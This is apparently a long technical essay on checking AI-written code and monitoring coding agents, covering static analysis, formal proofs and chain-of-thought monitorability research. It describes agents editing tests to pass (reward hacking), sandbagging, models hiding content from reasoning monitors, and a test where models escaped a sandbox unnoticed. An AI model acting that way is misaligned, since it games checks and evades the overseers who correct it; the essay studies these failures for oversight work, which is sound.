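Type checking tests whether each operation suits the kind of value it receives. Since `prices` holds integers, `p` and `best` must be integers too, and the function is declared to return an integer. The type checker therefore reports no error here, but it would report one for `return prices`.

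Data-flow analysis follows values along every path through the code. To check that no variable is used before it has a value, an analyser keeps a list of the variables that certainly have one. The list starts with `prices` and `limit`, and inside the `if` it also includes `p` and `best`. But the code inside the `if` may never run, and where paths meet again, the analyser keeps only the variables on every path's list. That excludes `best`, so the analyser warns about the last line. The warning is correct because the function crashes on the prices 8 and 9 with a limit of 6. The agent adds `best = 0` before the loop, and the warning disappears.

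Testing takes more effort because someone has to work out the right answers. With the prices 3, 5 and 8 and a limit of 6, the function correctly returns 5. With the same prices in the order 5, 3, 8, it returns 3, because it keeps the last price below the limit instead of the highest. Tests that used only ascending lists would miss this fault.

A formal proof covers all lists at once, but first someone has to write a specification, an exact statement of what the function should do. For a list $P$, a limit $L$ and a result $r$, either $r = 0$ and no price is below $L$, or

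$$r \in P, \qquad r < L, \qquad p \le r \ \text{ for every } p \in P \text{ with } p < L.$$

The usual proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after each pass. Here the invariant is that `best` is the highest price below the limit so far, or 0 if there has been none. The proof fails at the step where `best` is 5 and the next price is 3, because the function then changes `best` to 3. With the condition `if best < p < limit`, every pass preserves the invariant, and the function is correct for lists of any length. A failed proof doesn't always mean the code is wrong, because the proof tool may just need another hint.

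### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can determine correctly for every program whether it ever does something forbidden, such as deleting a user's files. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. For any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

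This is because such a tool would also solve the halting problem. For any program A that only does arithmetic, we can write a program B that runs A and then deletes the files. B deletes the files if and only if A finishes, so a tool that could always determine whether B deletes files could also determine whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every such program.

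The theorem concerns a single method for all programs, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that `highest_below` is correct once repaired. It also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a call to a delete function. A tool can get around the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs in a restricted language. Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) write in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software "generally must involve approximation".

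Another way around the theorem is to have the code's author supply a proof, so that the tool only has to check it. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about a program with checking statements that someone has supplied, and conclude that finding them is harder. This is a reason for overseers to ask an agent for a proof along with its code.

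### Missed bugs and false alarms

A static analyser that looks for a certain kind of fault is sound if it never misses one, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that flags every program is sound and one that flags nothing is complete. By Rice's theorem, no tool that always finishes can be both for a full programming language. The terms can be confusing because a "sound" dynamic analysis, which observes running programs, is typically one that warns only of true bugs (Smaragdakis, 2016).

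The original `highest_below` shows how false alarms arise. If every caller first made sure that some price was below the limit, the function would never crash, but an analyser that examined one function at a time would still warn about it. Designers often deliberately let their tools miss some bugs. For example, a Python program can build a function's name as text while running and then call that function. A sound analyser would have to assume that the call could do almost anything, and the resulting warnings would make the useful ones hard to find. Practical whole-program tools therefore ignore some of these possibilities.

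In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured both kinds of error for four analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 52% of which have a security flaw.

| Analyser | Flawed programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% |

The static analyzers SonarQube and Joern hardly distinguished flawed programs from safe ones. Of the programs SonarQube flagged, 51.9% were flawed, about the same share as among all the programs.

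One safe program stores text from a web user under one key of a table and harmless text under another, then uses the harmless text in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged it because they didn't track the keys separately. Many of the safe programs resemble flawed ones in this way, so the false-alarm rates may be lower on ordinary code. Requiring several tools to agree would not have helped much, since CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged more than half of the safe programs.

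Companies more often measure the share of alarms that are false, which depends on how common real bugs are. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms from an analyser that the Chinese technology company Tencent built for its own code. Reviewers had found 328 (76%) to be false. Checking an alarm took 10 to 20 minutes, so the false ones would have taken between 55 and 109 hours to check.

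Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite several studies in which false alarms were a main reason developers ignored or abandoned analysers. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) adds that most tools give little context for the problems they report. Developers can also add a marker to the code that silences a warning. Xiong and Zhang cite a finding that 50.8% of these markers weren't silencing any warning, though they could still hide a real flaw later.

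### Static analysis of AI-written code

Analysers regularly find flaws in AI-written code, but the number depends heavily on the code and the tool. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which Schreiber and Tippe found at least one weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. It also cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks.

Static analysis tools differ in how they work and which weaknesses they cover. Bandit checks a Python program's syntax tree, Semgrep looks for code that matches written rules, and CodeQL can follow data from one function to another. According to *PurpCode* (2025), Amazon's CodeGuru detected 11 of 25 critical types of weakness in AI-written code, and CodeQL only 4. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes adding GPT-4o as a second reviewer because CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses under study.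 An analyser may therefore report no problems in flawed code simply because it has no rule for the flaw.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares two static analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human judgement. Reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task was likely to provoke, and found it in 39%. Semgrep caught only 54% of the flawed programs, and 48% of its alarms were false. These two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so it flagged 40% of all the programs, almost the same share as the reviewers. CodeQL caught 34% of the flawed programs, and 33% of its alarms were false.

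| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Semgrep | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Flagging every program | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The last row is the same trivial rule that beat the internal error alarm described earlier. The analysers do better than that alarm, since a program they flag is clearly more likely than average to be flawed. Their weakness is that they miss flaws. One program was supposed to redirect users only to `example.com` but would have accepted `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to `evil.com`. Neither tool reported a problem.

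In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), Cobalt AI tested its own analyser, which can pass a suspicious calculation to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. In 250 programs written by five models, the analyser found 90 flaws and gave a concrete value that triggers each one. Six other analysers together flagged only two of the 90 programs, both for reasons unrelated to the flaws.

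A typical case is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for `n` integers of four bytes each. If the computer stores the product in 32 bits and `n` is $2^{30} + 1$, the product wraps around to 4, and the program reserves room for only one integer. The arithmetic is right, but Z3 could assign any value to `n`. The flaw matters only if such a value can reach that line and the program calculates sizes in 32 bits. Most current computers use 64. The 97.8% that the other tools missed is therefore a share of possible overflows, and nobody established how many of them an attacker could exploit.

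Blain and Noiseux also showed 89 of these programs to the models that had written them, and the models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. The researchers conclude that models write flaws they can identify. But the test included no safe programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

### Adding a language model as reviewer

Language models are good at removing false alarms. In the OWASP Benchmark, 98.3% of the safe programs were flagged by at least one of the four analysers. That share fell to 6.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the alarms as an agent that could explore the files, and to 23.0% when the same model gave a verdict from a single prompt. In Du and colleagues' study, methods combining static analysis with a language model removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, and the reviews cost at most 12 cents per alarm. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports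 cutting Semgrep's false alarms from 225 to 20.

The reviewer may also dismiss real flaws. Xiong and Zhang tested this on 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects, 19 of which pointed to genuine flaws. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for three models, all run in the OpenHands agent framework. GPT-5's total is smaller because two alarms are missing from its results.

| Model | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
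|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed the most false alarms, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. Stronger reviewers can remove false alarms without losing so many real flaws. On 50 alarms from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in another framework, SWE-agent, dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms and only one of 28 real flaws. The fixes for these projects' flaws appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them.

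An analyser's false reassurances may be more dangerous than its false alarms. Liu and Gao gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, along with notes from an analyser. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. False reassurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

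Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false reassurances rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes were false. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant. A reviewer that reads an agent's code could be similarly misled by the agent's comments, which may falsely claim that an input is already safe.

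### Code that comes with a proof

A proof avoids many of these problems because a small, reliable program can check it, even if its author is untrustworthy. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into the code, the specification and the proof. In the languages Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the author usually guides it step by step. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that language models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Models have since improved a great deal, so the difficulty is shifting from finding proofs to making sure they prove something useful.

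*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs pass verification without any check that their answers are right. It repeated an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a standard set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as the absence of certain crashes, but nothing about whether the answer was right. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model wasn't cheating by leaving it out.

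Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition, so at most that share could have proved anything about the result. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, but that is too strict a measure of meaningful proofs, because a postcondition can be complete without such a reference.

A postcondition can also be too weak. For example, a postcondition for `highest_below` might require only that the result is below the limit. The faulty version satisfies this whenever the limit is positive, and so does a function that contains only `return 0`.

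Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts only proofs that refer to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves. A stricter check turned each postcondition into a small program and tested whether that program accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, only 41% also passed this check and a similar check on the permitted inputs. Most of these programs therefore had specifications that did not fully capture the task.

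### Correct programs that nobody should accept

An agent that writes code can often also change the standard for judging it. If a test that expects 5 fails, the agent could fix `highest_below` or edit the test to expect 3. It could weaken a specification in the same way. Agents do sometimes tamper with tests, as the next section describes. This cheating is fairly easy to catch, because checking whether a test file has changed only requires comparing text, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The overseer can also keep the tests and the specification where the agent can't edit them.

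Determining a program's purpose is harder. A script that copies a folder to another computer every night is a backup if the user owns the other computer and theft if an attacker does, though the two scripts could be identical except for an address. The address helps only if the overseer knows who controls it and what the user allowed. Purpose therefore can't be determined from syntax alone, and behaviour doesn't fully determine it either, since two authors can write the same program for different reasons. An analyser can still help by listing every place where a program sends data, which leaves the overseer with much less to check.

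### Reasoning written as a program

A model can also write its reasoning as code. If a computer runs the code and returns the output as the answer, the code must have produced the answer, which isn't guaranteed with ordinary written reasoning.

But this doesn't reveal why the model wrote that program. If a model is asked for the highest price below 6 among 5, 3 and 8, it could write a loop that compares the prices, or just `print(5)`. Both programs produce the answer, but the second doesn't show how the model found it, since the model worked out the 5 outside the program. An observer can detect this by changing the prices and running the program again. That test won't reveal why a model chose one reasonable method over another, or whether a comment in the code is sincere.

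The guarantee holds only if someone runs the code. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of solving 1,113 problems, such as sorting, arithmetic and finding paths in networks. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted each problem three times with each method.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
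| The model reasons in prose | 17.2% |
| The model writes a program and works through it in its head | 17.4% |
| Python runs the same program | 48.8% |

Writing the reasoning as code made no measurable difference to accuracy until Python ran the code. In 33.1% of attempts, running the model's program in Python gave the right answer when the model had failed to follow the program correctly, while the reverse happened in only 1.6%. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness, but it gives a reason not to trust a program in a chain of thought just because it looks exact, since the model's answer differed from its program's output in about a third of attempts.

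### Checking reasoning against a recorded run

When a model reasons in prose about what a program does, researchers can check its statements against a trace, a step-by-step record of a real run. Liu and Gao did this with DeepSeek's chat model on 135 short Python programs. They extracted statements such as "this branch is taken" or "the loop runs four times" and compared them with the program's structure or a trace. None of the 337 statements about structure was wrong, and about 1% of the 920 statements about a particular run were wrong, mostly because the model miscounted lengths or loops.

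Some of the errors appeared in reasoning that still reached the right answer, so a right answer doesn't prove that the steps were correct. Correct steps don't prove that the reasoning was faithful either, because a model could already have the answer and describe the run correctly afterwards.

A trace predicted by a model is weaker evidence than a recorded one. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a program's state after a debugger command, such as running to the next line. Their largest model was right more than 90% of the time for the main commands. Such predictions are useful when a program can't run, for instance because part of it is missing. But if each prediction had an independent 90% chance of being right, all the predictions in a 20-step trace would be right only about 12% of the time. When the program can run,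 recording the trace with Python itself takes less computation and involves no guessing.

### Why the same methods don't work on a network

Compilers work out the paths a program can take by applying fixed rules. Language models have had to learn this from examples, and early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which older models were asked to draw the paths through 164 programs in a compiler's internal language. GPT-4 got 39 completely right, and Code Llama got none.

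Fixed rules also make it possible to prove that an analysis is sound. A simple analyser can track only the sign of each number. This is enough to show that the repaired `highest_below` never returns a negative number for any list, because `best` starts at zero and changes only to a positive price. The argument is sound because Python defines exactly what assignment and comparison do. Møller writes in the slides for *Static Program Analysis* that judging whether any analysis is sound requires a precise definition of the language's semantics.

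A network's weights also define an exact calculation. A transformer with a limited input length always finishes computing the next token, so one could in principle analyse it by trying every input, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. In practice there are too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary the size of Mellum's allows about $10^{47}$ inputs of only ten tokens.

The deeper difficulty is that no rules define what an activation stands for, as Python's rules define what `best` holds at each step. Researchers can propose that a certain direction in a model's activations means "opening bracket" or "this code is wrong" and test the idea, but they can't prove it without such a definition. Even the best-tested explanation in the earlier sections, Gao and colleagues' account of how a model counts brackets, has the same limit as a test of `highest_below`. It predicted the model's mistakes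 on the new inputs they tried, but it may not hold for others.

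## Monitoring a coding agent's reasoning and actions

Static analysis and tests check a finished program. But a coding agent can do damage while writing a good program, or pass the tests by cheating, so an overseer has to watch the whole session, from the user's request to the agent's final report. Applied to agents, the claim is that this monitoring is easier when the work is code.

### What a monitor sees

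Suppose an agent has to repair `highest_below`, the function from the previous section that should return the highest price below a limit but returns the last one instead. A test expects 5 for the prices 5, 3 and 8 and a limit of 6, and the function returns 3. The agent can make the test pass by correcting the function:

```diff
-        if p < limit:
+        if best < p < limit:
```

It can also make the test pass by changing what the test expects:

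```diff
-    assert highest_below([5, 3, 8], 6) == 5
+    assert highest_below([5, 3, 8], 6) == 3
```

Programmers call such a line-by-line comparison a diff, and their tools produce it automatically. It is one of four records that a session leaves.

| Record | If the agent corrects the function | If the agent edits the test |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Opens the files, edits one, runs the test | The same |
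| File changes | One line in the function | One line in the test |
| Test result | Pass | Pass |
| Chain of thought | Probably mentions that the function keeps the last price | May give the reason for changing the test |

The test result is useless here, and the diff settles the question only if the agent was not allowed to edit the test. Tests are sometimes wrong, and if the user had asked for the last price below the limit, editing the test would have been the right fix. The same diff can come from an agent that reasons that the test contradicts the request, which is legitimate, or from one that reasons that the function is too much trouble to fix, which is reward hacking.

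Few organisations have people read all of a coding agent's reasoning and actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is now common to have a language model review an agent's commands and their outputs, its chain of thought, or both. The monitor gets this record and a description of what to look for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things to look for.

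The monitor typically gives each session a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad sessions but also flags more good ones. The monitor can run after the session, or it can run before each action and block harmful commands before they execute.

### How to score a monitor

An earlier section showed that an alarm that flags nearly everything can get a high F1 score when most cases are bad. Researchers on monitorability mostly use a measure that avoids this:

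$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad sessions the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good sessions it does not flag. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags a random share $q$ of sessions scores $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. One that correctly classifies 80% of the bad sessions and 80% of the good ones scores 0.64. The internal error alarm that reached an F1 of 0.82 on Python problems would score about 0.03.

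OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments that use this measure. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
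- Outcome-property tests use a property of the result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats, and ask the monitor to predict it.

Intervention tests need a correction because a hint doesn't cause every answer that agrees with it. Suppose a model picks answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint pointing to B. The hint raises the rate by 60 percentage points, so it accounts for $0.6/0.8 = 75\%$ of the B answers in the hinted runs. The model would have given the rest anyway, so a monitor should not be penalized for not attributing them to the hint. The benchmark *MonitorBench* therefore divides the share of these B answers that the monitor attributes to the hint by the share the hint caused, and caps the result at 1. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adopts this scoring. A monitor that flagged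 60% of the B answers would score $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$. A monitor that flagged all of them would get the full score of 1, so the true negative rate matters as well.

Chance can also distort monitorability scores. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain that OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the intervention does nothing, the estimated effect is still above zero about half the time, and the monitor is then scored on detecting an influence that doesn't exist. OpenAI now uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a question shows a clear effect and the remaining 40% to compute the score. The change overturned an earlier finding that, on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, models seemed to become harder to monitor late in training. With the new method, too few questions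 showed any effect to give a meaningful score, so the apparent decline was noise.

A chain of thought can leave out steps and still get a good score. Guan and colleagues describe, for example, a model that multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 is 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that knows the fact can follow it. Monitoring fails if the text leaves out something the monitor needs, or includes it in a form the monitor can't understand.

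Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure these two conditions directly. They use a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. For a coding agent, the second question would be whether a programmer could write essentially the same change from the reasoning alone. The frontier models they tested did well. They warn that their method measures reasoning under ordinary conditions and can't replace tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

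### What reading the reasoning adds

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final answers alone. The monitor also improved faster with more reasoning time when it could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions.

Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. OpenAI described most frontier reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Results varied by behaviour, and scores were very low on a test of whether a monitor could detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

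Reward hacking is well suited to this kind of monitoring. The suite includes coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so an agent whose program passes must have cheated. Researchers can therefore label cheating reliably without judging the agent's motives, then test whether a monitor finds signs of it in the reasoning or the actions. OpenAI also uses chain-of-thought monitoring outside experiments to detect reward hacking in its frontier models and in the agents it runs internally.

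Penalising a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating can make its reasoning less informative, because the model can earn the reward by changing what it writes rather than what it does. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites several studies in which training against a monitor had this effect. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought for this reason.

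### Whether coding tasks or coding models are easier to monitor

OpenAI's averages across 24 environments can't show whether coding tasks are easier to monitor than others. Guan and colleagues also plotted GPT-5.4's scores for each released environment separately, but comparing the coding environments with the rest would still be unfair. The impossible coding tasks test whether a monitor can spot cheating, while a set of physics questions tests whether it can identify the theorem the model used. A difference between their scores could come from the subject or from what the monitor had to find.

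A fair comparison would look for the same behaviour in both subjects. Xiong and colleagues came closer to this by adding hints to questions about mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. They compared copies of their models saved during training and found that those easier to monitor on code were usually also easier to monitor on science and general knowledge. Mathematics fitted the pattern less well, possibly because many of its questions needed free-form answers and different hints. The results suggest that monitorability is largely a property of the model that carries over between subjects, which is some evidence against a special advantage for code. However, the code questions were multiple-choice and did not involve an agent editing files.

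The natural way to test whether further training on code makes a model easier to monitor is to run the same evaluations on a Codex model and the general model it came from. OpenAI has later added results for the full suite to the system cards of o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with partial results for o1, but these are all general models. GPT-5-Codex would be the most useful addition because it differs from GPT-5 mostly in its further training on coding tasks.

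Such a comparison would have to match the length of the reasoning, because longer reasoning alone would probably give the Codex version a higher score. The comparison should also include tasks other than coding, since Xiong and colleagues found that training on one subject can affect monitorability in another.

### What training on code does to the reasoning

Xiong and colleagues give the most direct evidence on this question. They started with two small models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that could already reason at length. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, science or instruction following (tasks that require an answer to meet stated constraints), and other copies on mixtures of these. The training rewarded only correct answers and the right format, so it did not directly encourage informative reasoning.

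The table shows how much g-mean² rose, averaged over both models and over test questions about science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
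| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Training on code made the models easier to monitor than training on mathematics or science did, which mildly supports the case for specialisation. However, training on instruction following helped more than training on code, and training on the full mixture helped most. A developer who wants readable reasoning would therefore do better to train on a broad mixture than on code alone.

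The gains for code are also less certain than they look. The early figure is the best result within the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Code and mathematics are equal at that stage, so code's lead over mathematics comes entirely from later training.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and to the models paying more attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers depended more on the written reasoning. Because the tests place hints in the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often. That makes hints easier to monitor for, but it might not help a monitor detect a bad motive that came from outside the prompt.

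Better performance was only weakly related to better monitorability, and the relationship differed between the two models. For the larger model, it was more clearly positive on code. Monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions, which is a bad sign for coding agents because their tasks are often much harder than multiple-choice questions. Allowing longer responses during training may also have reduced the gains in monitorability. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied the length of reasoning after training, not during it.

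Adding instruction following at the end of training helped. With 600 steps on the other three subjects followed by 600 on instruction following, the larger model peaked at 0.64 and the smaller one at 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 when trained on the three subjects alone. The same training sequence might work for a coding agent, but it would need testing on larger models and real programming sessions.

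At a much larger scale, OpenAI followed two of its own frontier training runs and found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. As in the smaller study, monitorability rose in the early steps. OpenAI cautioned that two runs provide little evidence and that much larger runs could have a different effect.

### The trend in 2026

By the end of 2026, the outlook had worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two abilities that could make a chain of thought less useful: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain.

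Better pretraining increases the first ability. OpenAI measures pretraining by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy described earlier. Models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning could solve more problems without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all the leading companies to publish both figures for their models.

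This finding is about models that predict text better than other models do, so low perplexity on code doesn't make it count against code models. Code is so predictable that even a mediocre model can have low perplexity on a repetitive language like Java.

Some design changes have a similar effect to better pretraining. For example, looped transformers pass activations through the same layers several times, which allows more computation before the model writes the next token. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

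In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text and took this as good news for monitoring. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but more post-training made models worse. In November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning text. The studies may have covered different kinds of training, but the March result is no longer generally reassuring.

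Neither ability measures monitorability itself. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the monitoring test. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning when told to may not do so unprompted.

Monitoring can also fail on tasks that are too hard for a model to solve without written steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell if something was a key factor in the model's answer. It finds failures even though it measures only cases in which the model needs the chain of thought to reach that answer. Similarly, a coding agent might have to write out a long plan to finish a task but never mention why it chose a particular library.

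#### AISI's tests

In its tests of unreleased models, AISI has tracked the properties that make a model monitorable. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same findings for a wider audience, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures.

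Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

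In another test, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for an unnamed model and less than 15% for earlier models.

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about $0.36 \times 0.45 = 16\%$ of all runs. The tested version was a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

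The sandbox test is relevant if the question is about coding agents. An agent acts on a computer through commands with exact definitions, so a complete log of them is very precise evidence of what it did. In the test, a monitor that saw only the actions still missed many escapes. Exact records are easy to collect, but a person or another system still has to recognise what the recorded actions mean.

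#### GPT-6 Astra

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers told them to. OpenAI's system card adds that Astra was still less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But Astra scored lower than earlier models on the standard monitorability tests, according to a passage from the card quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. Its reasoning contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved.

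The post predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. That may be too pessimistic, because developers can take steps to preserve it. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

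Training could help as well. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The quantity behind this is mutual information,

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

where $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If two answers seem equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, and the reasoning has provided 0.53. The method doesn't involve a monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one.

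Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models the researchers had not altered. The objective has a gap for code, because reasoning that simply stated the finished program would be very informative about the output without giving any reason for it.

The evidence for these trends comes from general models, and much of it from mathematics problems and questions with hints. Nothing in it suggests that coding agents are exempt, since the leading ones are the same general models.

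### How many alarms are real

How well a monitor works in practice also depends on how often agents misbehave. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, reported in August 2026 that severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions it examined. Overselling, in which an agent exaggerates the quality of its work, occurred in 1.8%. Both rates were near zero in Transluce's own sessions.

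In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sessions, 1.9% are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad sessions | Good sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 171 | about 490 | about 661 |
| No alarm | 19 | about 9,320 | about 9,339 |
| Total | 190 | 9,810 | 10,000 |

Only about 26% of the alarms are real, yet this monitor's g-mean² is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, well above any score in the study by Xiong and colleagues. The measure is independent of the base rate by design, so it is useful for comparing models but poor for estimating a reviewer's workload. At ten minutes per alarm, checking the false ones would take about 82 hours.

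The monitor's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the rate of bad sessions where it is used. If 0.1% of 10,000 sessions were bad, the same monitor would catch 9 of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. An organisation whose sessions resemble Transluce's own could have a rate this low, but one whose sessions resemble the public ones would not. The two sets may differ in their users, tasks or agents, so neither rate is a safe substitute for measuring an organisation's own sessions.

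False alarms also make it hard to measure how often agents misbehave. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 5% of sessions even if no agent ever misbehaved. Establishing a misbehavior rate near 2% requires either a much more precise detector or checking the flagged sessions by hand.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If another reviewer with the same error rates looked at the 661 flagged sessions, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 154 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain. Then 86% of the alarms would be real, but the two checks together would miss 36 bad sessions instead of 19. The real improvement would be smaller, because two language models reading the same record will often make the same mistakes.

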